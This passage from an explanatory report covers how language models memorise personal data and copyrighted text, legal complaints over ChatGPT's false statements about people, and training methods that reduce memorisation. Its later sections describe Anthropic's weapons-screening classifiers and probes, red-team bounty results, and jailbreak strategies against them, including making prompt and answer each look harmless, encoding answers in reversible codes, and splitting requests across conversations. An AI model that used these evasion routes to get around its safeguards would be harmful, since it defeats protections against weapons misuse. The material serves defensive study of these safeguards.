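These results make it hard to argue that language models never contain personal data. Hamburg's paper had suggested that extraction would usually take disproportionate effort, but this attack cost only $200. Nasr and colleagues could not choose whose data they received, though, so the attack showed that the model contained strangers' contact details without giving a particular person a way to check for their own.

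*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) addresses that problem with a later test, which measures whether a model associates a named person with a particular fact. To test a place of birth, for example, the method gives the model a sentence about the person's birthplace and calculates how strongly the model predicts the true answer and several false ones. The basic score is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, calculated from the probabilities of its tokens as in the tests on books, so a more probable answer has a lower score. After calibrating the scores and repeating the comparison with differently worded prompts, Staufer checks whether the true answer ranks above the false ones. If the model ranks the correct town first among many plausible towns, it has probably learned the association, even if it would not state it in a chat.

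Staufer tested what 15 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, had memorised about 200 people. Models had memorised more about people with a larger presence on the web, and larger models had memorised more than smaller ones. This suggests that the weights contain much more about a senator than about a typical private citizen. An authority could use such a test to decide which facts a developer should try to remove. But the test needs the model's token probabilities, which companies do not always reveal, and a fact may rank highly because of a good guess. For example, a model could place someone with a Norwegian name in Oslo without having learned anything about them.

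### The Holmen complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway, asked ChatGPT what it knew about him. It produced a story in which he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, but the story correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. The privacy organisation noyb, which describes the case in *AI hallucinations* (2025), complained to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model to eliminate inaccurate results. It also suggested a fine.

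By the time noyb filed the complaint, OpenAI had added web search to ChatGPT. When someone asked about Holmen, ChatGPT looked him up and no longer produced the murder story. Web search helped him without a name block or any known attempt to remove the story from the model. It does not help when ChatGPT answers without searching or when a developer uses the model without web search.

noyb argues that the GDPR applies to data inside a company's systems as much as to data it shows to users, and that hiding a false statement therefore isn't enough. It adds that Holmen cannot be sure the false information is gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model. The first point is sound if the weights or stored chats really contain the statement. The second is less convincing. As far as anyone has shown, the murder story was not in the training data, so there may be no document to leave out. A retrained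 model could produce the same story or a different one. Removing what little accurate information the model had about Holmen might even make this worse, since models often make things up when they know little about a person.

In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), Jansen and Meyerdierks think a false output's status as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. A user who requests a crime story about a named neighbour knows the result is fiction. Holmen asked a factual question and received what looked like a factual answer, so his case for protection is much stronger.

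No authority has yet decided the matter. Ireland took over the complaint in 2025, and noyb listed it as pending 20 months after filing. In an earlier complaint, filed with the Austrian authority in April 2024, noyb said that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI had replied that it could not correct the date but could block data for certain prompts. According to noyb's announcement at the time, OpenAI also said that doing this would block everything about the person. The trade-off is the same as in Hood's case, though the error was much less damaging. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* listed the Austrian case as pending after two years and five months.

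In May 2026, four Canadian privacy regulators published the results of a joint investigation of OpenAI. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT*, OpenAI broke Canadian privacy law in how it trained earlier models. It has since retired those models and significantly limited the personal information it uses to train new ones. Quebec's regulator still considered the issue of consent unresolved. If only the developer holds a model, retiring it deals with the data in its weights more thoroughly than any filter.

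In November 2026, Belgium's data protection authority ordered a chatbot company to stop training on users' sensitive conversations without their explicit consent. The company has four months to comply, after which it faces penalties of up to €2,000 a day, according to the authority's *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*. The authority allowed the company to keep training on ordinary conversations. An output filter could not have fixed the violation, because the violation was using the conversations for training, whether or not the chatbot repeated them.

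### When blocking serves the person

For someone in Hood's position, speed probably matters most. A person can lose a job over a false accusation long before an authority decides a complaint or a developer finishes training a new model, while a filter can take effect almost immediately. OpenAI could also undo a mistaken block quickly, lifting the one on "David Mayer" about a week after the first Reddit post without changing the model. A developer whose unlearning had damaged the model's knowledge of every David Mayer might have had to go back to an earlier version.

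Blocking also works when the model has made up a claim, so there is no learned fact to erase. A filter can block a false murder allegation even if no one knows which training documents combined to produce it. Retraining is a poor remedy here, and current research on unlearning gives little guidance because it often uses invented people whose details researchers deliberately taught to the model.

Someone who objects to the use of their data, such as medical details that ended up in a training set, may reasonably want the company to stop holding it in any form, but a filter leaves it in the weights. People can also still reach the data in other ways. In 2024, the names blocked in ChatGPT caused no errors for developers who used OpenAI's API. A customer who fine-tunes a model may recover text that it had stopped producing, as happened with novels. Meta could not honour a removal request for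 copies of Llama on other people's computers by filtering its own chatbot.

Secrecy makes blocking less useful to the people it is meant to protect. Zittrain found out by accident that his name was blocked. Someone who asks for a block can check ChatGPT's answers but cannot see how OpenAI implemented the block, whether it covers other products, or whether the next model will need a new request. OpenAI could fix part of this without changing the technology by notifying people when it blocks their names and giving them a way to appeal.

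Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, in *Forget Me Not?* (2026), recommend using filters for everyday protection and reserving retraining or unlearning with stronger guarantees for legally significant requests, in proportion to the harm. They accept that suppression is cheaper and easier to apply at scale, but think it often falls short of what the right to erasure requires. This division is sensible for true information that should never have been in the training data. It works less well for Holmen, because his complaint is legally significant but retraining or unlearning might do nothing for him.

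A developer could collect erasure requests and apply them all the next time it trains a model. It could also save copies of the model before training on the data that people are most likely to challenge, and return to one of those copies when necessary. Or it could use differential privacy, which aims to limit in advance how much a model can learn from any single record. But a researcher at the 2025 meeting warned that developers may increasingly update an existing base model instead of training from scratch. A promise to leave someone's data out of future training would then not remove what the base model had already learned.

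## Training models to memorise less

A request to erase someone's data comes after the model has learned it, but developers can make a model less likely to memorise exact wording as it trains, whether the text is a chapter of a novel or a home address. They can remove repeated text from the training data, skip some tokens during training, or add noise. Other developers accept that a model will memorise some of its training data, so they train it only on text that anyone may copy.

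### Removing duplicates

Each training step adjusts the model's weights to make each token in a stretch of text slightly more probable given the tokens before it. A passage that appears once moves the weights slightly towards reproducing it, and later text moves them in other directions, whereas a passage that appears a hundred times moves them in nearly the same way a hundred times.

In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) measured how repetition affects memorisation. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 83 billion tokens. Nearly all of this was educational web text, but they mixed in excerpts from public-domain books, repeating them between 1 and 128 times. The smallest model needed about 64 exposures before it recited much of an excerpt, the middle one about 32, and the largest about 16. After 128 exposures, the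 largest model could continue 248 of 500 excerpts perfectly for 8,000 tokens, given the first 50. The researchers extrapolate that a model with 70 billion parameters might need only two or three exposures, though that is far beyond the sizes they tested. Their results also fit an earlier finding from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), that the chance of memorisation rises by roughly the same amount each time repetitions double.

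Deduplication means finding repeated text and keeping one copy. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) used a Bloom filter for this, the same data structure that MemFree uses to block copied output. It treated two documents as duplicates if more than 90% of their 20-grams matched. According to Xu and colleagues, *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) showed that deduplication substantially reduces memorisation without hurting the model's performance, and *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) showed that it makes extraction attacks less successful.

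Since deduplication takes few resources and doesn't hurt performance, developers have little reason to skip it. But like a matching filter, deduplication misses copies with small changes scattered through the text. A rule like the one above also compares only whole documents, so a poem that appears in a thousand different essays stays in the data a thousand times. Some text is too sensitive to include even once. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* gives the examples of bank passwords and medical records.

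Developers also repeat text on purpose when they run short of good material. After removing duplicates, Kandpal and colleagues trained one model on some of their sources up to 16 times.

### The goldfish loss

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, keep the repeated text but stop the model from learning all of it. In ordinary training, the loss is a number that measures how badly the model predicted each token, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. The goldfish loss ignores some of the tokens:

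loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ × log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Gᵢ is 1 if token xᵢ counts and 0 if training ignores it, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. On average, training ignores one token in every k.

Suppose a model is trained on "The dog barked at the moon" but isn't corrected on its prediction of "at". It still reads the whole sentence and learns to predict "the" after "The dog barked at". If it later starts to recite the sentence, it has to guess the word after "The dog barked" from what it knows of English.

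That guess is easy, but a long passage requires many of them, and a wrong guess changes the text the model uses to predict everything after it. Hans and colleagues illustrate this with a model that gives each memorised token a probability of 99.9%. It would reproduce 256 tokens perfectly 77% of the time. If it had to guess every third token, and each guess had a 95% chance of being right, it would reproduce the whole passage only 1% of the time. For a passage of 16 tokens, the chance would fall only from 98% to 75%.

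Training must ignore the same tokens each time a passage appears. If it chose them at random each time, the model would eventually learn every token. Ignoring every fourth position in a training sequence would fail too, since a news article may start at a different position on each site that republishes it. Hans and colleagues therefore use a hash function, which turns the h tokens before each position into a number between 0 and 1. The number looks random but is always the same for the same tokens. If it is below 1/k, training ignores the token at that position.

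A small h can stop the model from learning common phrases. With h at 7, for example, it might never learn that "Power" completes "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power". A large h makes this rare, but the hash can't be calculated for a document's opening tokens because too little text comes before them. Hans and colleagues chose 13, because two documents rarely share 13 tokens in a row unless one copies the other.

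In their harshest test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. With the ordinary loss it memorised 84 of them word for word, and with the goldfish loss at k = 4 it memorised none. They also trained smaller models on 20 billion tokens of web text, in which 2,000 Wikipedia passages appeared 50 times each. With k at 3 or 4, the models reproduced about as much of those passages as a model that had not been trained on them. In 81% of cases, the k = 4 model's output first departed from a passage at a token the loss had ignored, which supports their explanation of how the method works.

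The goldfish models did about as well as ordinary ones on standard tests, but learned more slowly. At k = 4, a model learns from only three-quarters of the tokens it processes, so it must process 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion.

### Tests on larger models

Hans and colleagues left open whether the method would work on much larger models, which memorise more. Three later projects suggest that it does.

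- Xu and colleagues used k = 50, which ignores only 2% of tokens, in their experiment with repeated book excerpts. They scored each output by the longest sequence of tokens it shared with the original in the same order, allowing gaps, as a share of the passage. Unrelated texts score about 0.18 on this measure. After 128 exposures, their largest model scored above 0.95 on most excerpts with ordinary training and stayed below 0.4 with the goldfish loss. It did slightly better than the ordinary model on most standard tests.
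- *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports on further training of existing models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. With k = 2, the rate of exact copying stayed close to that for text outside the experiment. It rose slightly for the largest model, probably because that model had already memorised some of the ignored tokens during its original training.
- Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, used the goldfish loss for the whole main training run of Apertus, a family of open-weight models from Swiss public institutions. The two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Both scored about 0.18 on book passages that the developers had inserted up to 128 times, even when the prompt contained 5,000 tokens of the original.

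Apertus is the best evidence that the goldfish loss is practical for a full-sized model. According to its download page (Swiss AI, *Apertus 70B 2509*), the model averaged 67.5 on six language tests, against 67.3 for Llama 3.1 70B. The two models were trained on different data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the goldfish loss, but any harm to performance cannot have been very large. The developers kept the method, with the same settings, for the next version. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes extending it to the tokens that represent images and sound.

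The method failed on some famous texts. Of 10,672 inserted passages, Apertus reproduced 22 with a score of at least 0.7, all from canonical works, including Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. These works also appear all over the web, often with different line breaks, which change the tokens and therefore the hash. Training therefore ignored different words in different copies, so the model could learn each missing word from another copy. Hans and colleagues had warned about near-duplicates and recommended standardising text before hashing it. This weakness is a problem for copyright because widely quoted bestsellers are the books most likely to exist in many versions and the ones researchers have extracted most fully from other models.

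The method also works poorly for personal details. If a home address takes up ten tokens, training at k = 50 has only an 18% chance of skipping any of them. At k = 4 the chance is 94%, but whether a token is skipped depends on the 13 tokens before it, which always include some of the text before the address. If the address appears on several websites in different sentences, training skips different parts of it each time, and the model may learn all of it.

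### Knowledge that recitation tests miss

A model can retain a good deal of information about a text without reciting it. Hans and colleagues tried a membership inference attack, in which someone who already has a document tests whether the model trained on it. Against the goldfish models, the better of their two attacks identified more than 60% of the training documents while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of others. They also tried to recover text with a search that tracks 30 possible continuations at once. The model with k = 3 resisted this search, but models that ignored fewer tokens revealed more text.

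Another experiment by Xu and colleagues shows more clearly how a recitation test can mislead. They replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each training sequence with unrelated text, so that the repeated excerpt always began deep inside the sequence. With this change alone, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on excerpts it had seen 128 times fell from 0.97 to 0.18. But the model still predicted these excerpts much better than those it had seen only once. It typically gave each correct token a probability of about 28%, compared with 1% for excerpts seen once (calculated from the perplexity scores they report). The weights still held a lot of information about the repeated excerpts, so the change in position may only have made them harder to extract, although the researchers present it as a simple way to reduce memorisation. Fine-tuning made commercial models reproduce novels that they would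 not recite before, so a developer who relies on either method should also test it against fine-tuning.

### Differential privacy

Tests of this kind can always miss an attack that nobody has tried. Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit that holds against every attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The common definition of approximate unlearning borrows its inequality from here. Let D be a training set and D′ the same set with one record removed or blanked out. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

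Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. The term δ allows for a tiny chance that the limit fails.

If ε is 2, then e² is about 7.4, so including a record in the training data can make any outcome at most 7.4 times as likely, apart from δ. Suppose a model trained without a certain record would have a one-in-a-million chance of completing a sentence with the telephone number from that record. If the record had been included, the chance could be at most about 7.4 in a million. The limit is less reassuring for information that the model might well produce without the record. If that chance was 20%, the definition allows it to rise as high as 89%.

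The definition applies to the model itself, not just to its answers, so the limit still holds for the original training data even if someone jailbreaks the model, studies its weights, or fine-tunes it on other text.

To meet the definition, developers change how each training step uses its examples. For every example in a batch, the program calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the change in the weights that the example calls for. Ordinary training averages the gradients and moves the weights accordingly, so an unusual example with a large gradient can have a large effect. Private training adds two operations:

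1. Clipping shrinks any gradient longer than a chosen limit C. A gradient g becomes g × min(1, C/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is its length, so no example can contribute more than C.
2. The program adds the clipped gradients together and then adds random noise, with a typical size in proportion to C. The noise hides whether any single example was present.

It then divides by the batch size and updates the weights. Every step reveals a little about the data, so the developer has to add up the privacy loss over the whole training run and choose enough noise to keep the total within the privacy budget.

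The amount of noise added in private training doesn't depend on the batch size, so the noise has less effect in a larger batch. Private training therefore needs large batches, which take a lot of computation. The noise also makes training less stable, as Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of a model trained this way.

### VaultGemma

VaultGemma has 1 billion parameters and was, at its release in September 2025, the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Some developers apply the technique only to fine-tuning, which does nothing about text that the model memorised earlier. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), gives a privacy budget of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 steps, each using about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 53 trillion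 tokens. That is over three times as many as Apertus 70B was trained on, for a model with a seventieth of the parameters.

To test for memorisation, the team gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of the training data and compared the next 50 it generated with the original. They counted exact matches and near matches, where up to 10% of the text differed. They found neither kind from VaultGemma, while every Gemma model trained in the ordinary way had memorised a measurable amount. Small models memorise less anyway, so this test gives little evidence of how a larger private model would do, though the mathematical guarantee doesn't depend on model size.

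The loss of performance was severe:

| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a description continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not given |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The team says that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Gemma 3's newer design and training recipe may explain part of its lead. The especially large drop on trivia makes sense, though, because a model learns an obscure fact from only a few documents, and private training limits how much it can learn from each.

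### Facts that appear in many sequences

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens. It limits how much the model could change if that sequence were missing and everything else stayed the same. If a telephone number appears in several sequences, the model can still learn it from the others. The standard limit for m sequences is e^(mε), so with ε at 2 it grows from 7.4 for one sequence to about 400 for three and 485 million for ten, which is too high to provide any protection.

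Developers can also introduce repetition. Google sampled some documents up to seven times for VaultGemma's training data, and each copy counts as a separate sequence under the guarantee. Even a person whose address appears on a single web page might therefore have a limit of e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. The team found no memorised text, so the model's behaviour was much better than this worst case.

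To protect all the information about a person, the developer would have to group every sequence that mentions that person and limit the combined effect of those sequences on the model. Developers don't have the information to do this. OpenAI, for example, has said that it keeps no index of the people in its training data.

Some memorisation is unavoidable because models learn from repetition. A model should learn from hundreds of articles that a bribery scandal happened, but it learns an address that a harassment campaign has posted on hundreds of pages in the same way. Hans and colleagues see an advantage for the goldfish loss here, because it can resist memorisation of a document that appears many times. This holds for exact copies, but the method works less well when the copies vary, as the canonical works in Apertus show. Neither method is much use against hazardous knowledge, which many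 documents explain in different words. Developers therefore try to filter it out of the training data.

### Training only on openly licensed text

Kandpal and colleagues built the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, to test whether a developer could train a good model using only public-domain and openly licensed text. The public-domain material includes old books and American government documents. The open licences let anyone use, change and share the text for any purpose, so the team left out text whose licence forbids commercial use or adaptation.

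Much of the work was checking licences. People often repost a protected work under an open licence that they had no right to grant, so the team rejected sources unless it was confident that the copyright holder had chosen the licence. For web pages, it searched for Creative Commons notices and then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand, because a notice may cover only one picture on a page. It also excluded text written by other language models. Some protected text probably remains, such as quotations from recent books in government reports.

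The team used a filtered version of the Common Pile to train two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The 1-trillion-token model beat models of the same size and training budget, such as the original Llama 7B, on more than half of the tests. It was strong on academic knowledge and programming but weaker on everyday common sense, perhaps because the Common Pile has few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport.

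These comparisons used models from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, which trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests. Most of that gap probably comes from the amount of training, but a developer who uses only open text can't easily close it. The 2-trillion-token Comma model already had to repeat some sources 16 times in training, which was about the number of exposures that made Xu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model start reciting text.

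A model trained on openly licensed text still memorises, but the texts it can recite are openly licensed. Reciting public-domain books raises no copyright problem, but many open licences require credit, and Kandpal and colleagues note that researchers don't yet know how to trace a model's output to the documents behind it. Open licences also don't protect privacy. Court decisions, for example, are in the public domain and full of names. The team replaced email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders, but this kind of pattern search doesn't remove personal details described in prose, such as an account of someone's divorce.

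### Guarantees, costs and later complaints

| Method | Guarantee | Main cost | If someone complains after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | None | Processing the data once | Retrain or filter |
| Goldfish loss | None, but strong test results for long passages | Up to a third more text to read at k = 4, little at k = 50 | Retrain or filter |
| Differential privacy | A limit on the effect of each sequence | Much weaker model, very large batches | The limit already covers a single sequence |
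| Openly licensed text | As reliable as the licence records | Less text, and gaps in everyday topics | Fewer copyright complaints, otherwise retrain or filter |

For a developer worried about its model reproducing novels, deduplication combined with the goldfish loss gives the most protection for the money. For a hospital that wants to train on patient records, the guarantee from differential privacy may justify the weaker model, provided that the hospital can group the records by patient.

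Differential privacy is the only one of these methods that addresses a complaint before anyone makes it. If a person's data appeared in one sequence, a model trained with an ε of 2 already meets the definition of approximate unlearning for that sequence, so the developer doesn't have to do anything further. A regulator might reasonably object that the factor of 7.4 allowed by this ε is a loose standard for erasure.

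The developers of Apertus removed personal information from the training data, respected websites' opt-outs and used the goldfish loss, but still planned an output filter for deletion requests that arrive later. In the model's use policy, quoted in the Open Source Initiative forum discussion *Apertus*, they promise a regularly updated file of hash values that users can apply to the model's output. Hashes let a filter recognise personal data without listing it openly, although someone could work out a telephone number by hashing every possible number and comparing the results.

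Swiss AI advises users to download the filter every six months, but states on the same page that "Currently no output filter is provided." Even when the filter exists, it will work only for people who choose to run it. According to the forum discussion, anyone may pass the model on under its open-source licence, and people who receive it that way do not have to accept the use policy that mentions the filter.

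## Classifiers that screen for weapons information

A filter for hazardous knowledge has to judge what a text means, so developers use classifiers. A list of hash values can be used to recognise a telephone number, but not instructions for making a weapon, because the same instructions can be written in countless ways. The best-documented classifiers are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with the company's Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They do not remove the knowledge from the models.

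### Training a classifier from written rules

A classifier learns from labelled examples, and real conversations about building weapons are fortunately rare. Anthropic therefore has language models write the examples, as Sharma, Tong and colleagues explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The process starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what to block and what to allow. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include high-school chemistry and common medicines. Anthropic then follows four steps:

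1. A model without refusal training writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Software turns these into many more examples by translating and rephrasing them and by imitating known jailbreaks.
3. A model invents new attacks, which Anthropic adds to the collection.
4. Anthropic mixes in ordinary harmless text and fine-tunes a language model to tell harmful examples from harmless ones.

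The permitted categories matter because a classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry might learn to block all chemistry. To cover a new threat or stop a common false alarm, Anthropic can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier without changing the main model.

The first system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the answer. A chatbot displays its answer as it writes, so the second classifier can't wait until the answer is finished. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

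To learn this, the classifier needs practice at judging unfinished text. Each training example has a label y, which is 1 if the whole text is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the classifier's estimates after each of the T tokens, training reduces

loss = λ × L + Σ −[y × log pₜ + (1 − y) × log(1 − pₜ)]

where the sum runs over all T tokens. L is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which keeps the classifier from drifting too far from normal language, and λ sets how much it counts. For a harmful text, an estimate of 0.9 adds only about 0.1 to the loss, while an estimate of 0.1 adds 2.3. The classifier therefore does best if it recognises a harmful answer early.

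When the classifier is in use, a single high estimate stops the answer. During training, Sharma and colleagues therefore gradually shift the calculation from using each estimate to using the highest estimate so far.

### Over 3,000 hours of attacks

Anthropic tested a prototype by red-teaming, in which people try to break a system to find its weaknesses. The company mainly looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't easily tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so getting only occasional answers would be of limited help.

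Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 actively participated. It gave them ten questions about weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten. A language model compared their results with answers from a version of Claude without safeguards, and counted a question as answered if the result had at least half as much relevant detail. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent about 4,700 hours on the task (90% confidence interval roughly 3,200 to 7,400).

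None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no participant answered more than six, even with all of that person's reports combined. One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a software bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier triggered. Anthropic later wrote that a bounty programme against its first classifiers had produced one universal jailbreak. The paper reports none, so Anthropic may have meant another round of testing.

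Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. The prompts succeeded only about 16% of the time against a model with no safeguards, because many of them had changed the question so much that the answer was useless even when the model complied. Refusal training reduced this only to 14%. Adding the prompt classifier cut it to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. These figures suggest that refusal training adds little against determined attackers, but they don't show how it performs against jailbreaks in general, because the participants wrote the prompts to attack a system with classifiers.

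The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. No company could sell such a product, so the 3,000 hours are weak evidence about any system that people would want to use.

Anthropic then built a more practical version with more permitted categories, a smaller classifier model and rules that covered only chemical weapons. It blocked 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for refusal training alone. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Running the classifiers took 23.7% more computation. With the broader rules from the bounty programme, the improved system refused about 1.74% of traffic, so the narrower rules partly explain the small rise in refusals.

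### Judging the prompt and the answer together

In further testing, Anthropic found that people could get past the first system by making the prompt and the answer each look harmless when read alone. These methods often made the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74%, but it scored 49% under one method and 32% under another. An attacker may get past the filter but receive a poor answer. The gap between the two methods suggests that attackers could find others that reduce the model's capability less.

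Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with its prompt. They then looked for ways to reduce the compute it needed, and had people attack four designs in turn. Participants now tried to get answers to eight questions, and the top reward was between $25,000 and $35,000. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

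| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by testers | Rate per million queries | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers (old design) | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 150 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 28 |
| Two-stage system with a probe (final design) | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | 3.5 |

Four of the 13 vulnerabilities in the old design worked on all eight questions, and testers reported spending 27 hours on average to find each one. Only one method worked on all eight against the exchange classifier, and finding it took 100 hours.

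These counts are small, so the exact ratios between the designs mean little. If the exchange classifier had been no better than the old design, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities on average in 226,000 queries, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time. Under the same assumption for the final design, the chance of finding one or none is about 12%. These calculations treat the queries as independent, but they aren't, because one person may send thousands of variations on an idea. The trend is still encouraging, particularly because Anthropic gave testers of the last two designs example questions with their scoring guides.

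The two-stage design saves money because a small classifier checks all traffic and sends only about 10% of it to a larger, more accurate one. The small classifier is allowed to be oversensitive because the conversations it flags get a second check rather than a refusal.

In the bounty programme, nobody found a way to make the two-stage system answer all eight questions as fully as an unguarded model. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and "substantial effort". The bounty results therefore don't show that a system would withstand better-equipped attackers. This limitation also applies to the final design, for which participants found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks.

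### Probes inside the model

The final design replaces the small first-stage classifier with a probe. As a model processes each token, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text so far and that the model uses to predict what comes next. A probe is a simple formula that takes these numbers and estimates whether the conversation is harmful. If ψₜ is the list of activations at token t, the probe calculates

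zₜ = w · ψₜ + b

and converts the score zₜ into a probability with 1/(1 + e^(−zₜ)). The weights w say how strongly each activation counts as evidence of harm, and b shifts the overall score. Training the probe means choosing w and b. The model's own weights stay the same.

Cunningham and colleagues found two changes that made the probe much more accurate. They averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word couldn't set off an alarm. They also gave more weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. A harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same sentence, and ordinary training would push the probe to give that sentence a high score. With the new weighting, the probe can give the opening a low score and flag the answer only if harmful text follows.

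Since the model has to calculate its activations anyway, the probe costs almost nothing. In an example that the researchers work out for Google's Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe also makes different mistakes from a classifier that reads text, so the two are more accurate together than either is alone. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier, and the system combines their scores:

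final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic puts the total added computation at about 1%.

A probe falls between an output filter and a change to the model. Like a filter, it leaves the weights unchanged and can be switched off, but it reads the model's internal activations and not just its text. Only someone who runs the model can use a probe, so a company that receives only text from another firm's model cannot add its own. Each probe works only on the model it was built for, because activations mean different things in different models. If a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, a separate classifier can still read the text as before, but the probe may become less accurate as the activations change. Like a filter, a probe offers no protection once someone has stolen the weights.

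### Counting false alarms

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the final system on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and recorded what it would have blocked. The refusal rate was 0.05%, or 500 exchanges per million. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from 0.38%, or 3,800 per million.

This comparison probably overstates the new design's advantage. The 0.38% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the rules and traffic were different. Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the old design and ran it on production traffic, where it refused 0.073%, or 730 in a million. The final system refused about a third fewer. The exchange classifier and the two-stage system refused slightly fewer still, at 380 and 360 in a million.

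Even if the system blocks only 500 exchanges in a million, most of the people it blocks are probably innocent. Suppose that ten exchanges in a million are real attempts to get help with a weapon, and the system catches all of them. The other 490 blocks, or 98%, are false alarms. An operator would therefore need much better evidence than a block to justify reporting or banning a user.

A chemist may see false alarms regularly, while someone who uses Claude to plan holidays may never see one. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals increased more for chemistry questions than for general traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

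### Arguments that no filter can be complete

Two theoretical papers argue that filters will always have gaps, however good the training data.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers a filter that checks only the model's answer. Suppose a user can have the model write its answer in any reversible code, and only the user knows how to reverse it. The coded text carries the same information as the original, so a filter that forbids one should forbid both. But for any forbidden text and any permitted one, some code turns the first into the second, so any harmless-looking answer could hide a forbidden one. To be certain of stopping forbidden content, the filter would have to block everything.

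The proof assumes that the model can apply any code correctly, that the user might know any code, and that the filter never sees the prompt. Real models make mistakes with complicated codes, as the drop in science scores under attack suggests. An exchange classifier also reads the prompt, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that this proof doesn't cover such systems.

They make two other arguments that still apply. One uses Rice's theorem, from the theory of computation, which implies that no general procedure can correctly determine from any program's code whether the program will behave in a forbidden way. The theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, but judging real programs is also difficult, as makers of antivirus software know. It rules out a filter that is always right, but still allows a cautious one that blocks whatever it can't analyse and so raises more false alarms.

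They also argue that someone may be able to assemble forbidden information from permitted pieces requested in separate conversations. A filter that examines one conversation at a time can't detect this. But the person has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together, so this weakness should help experts more than novices.

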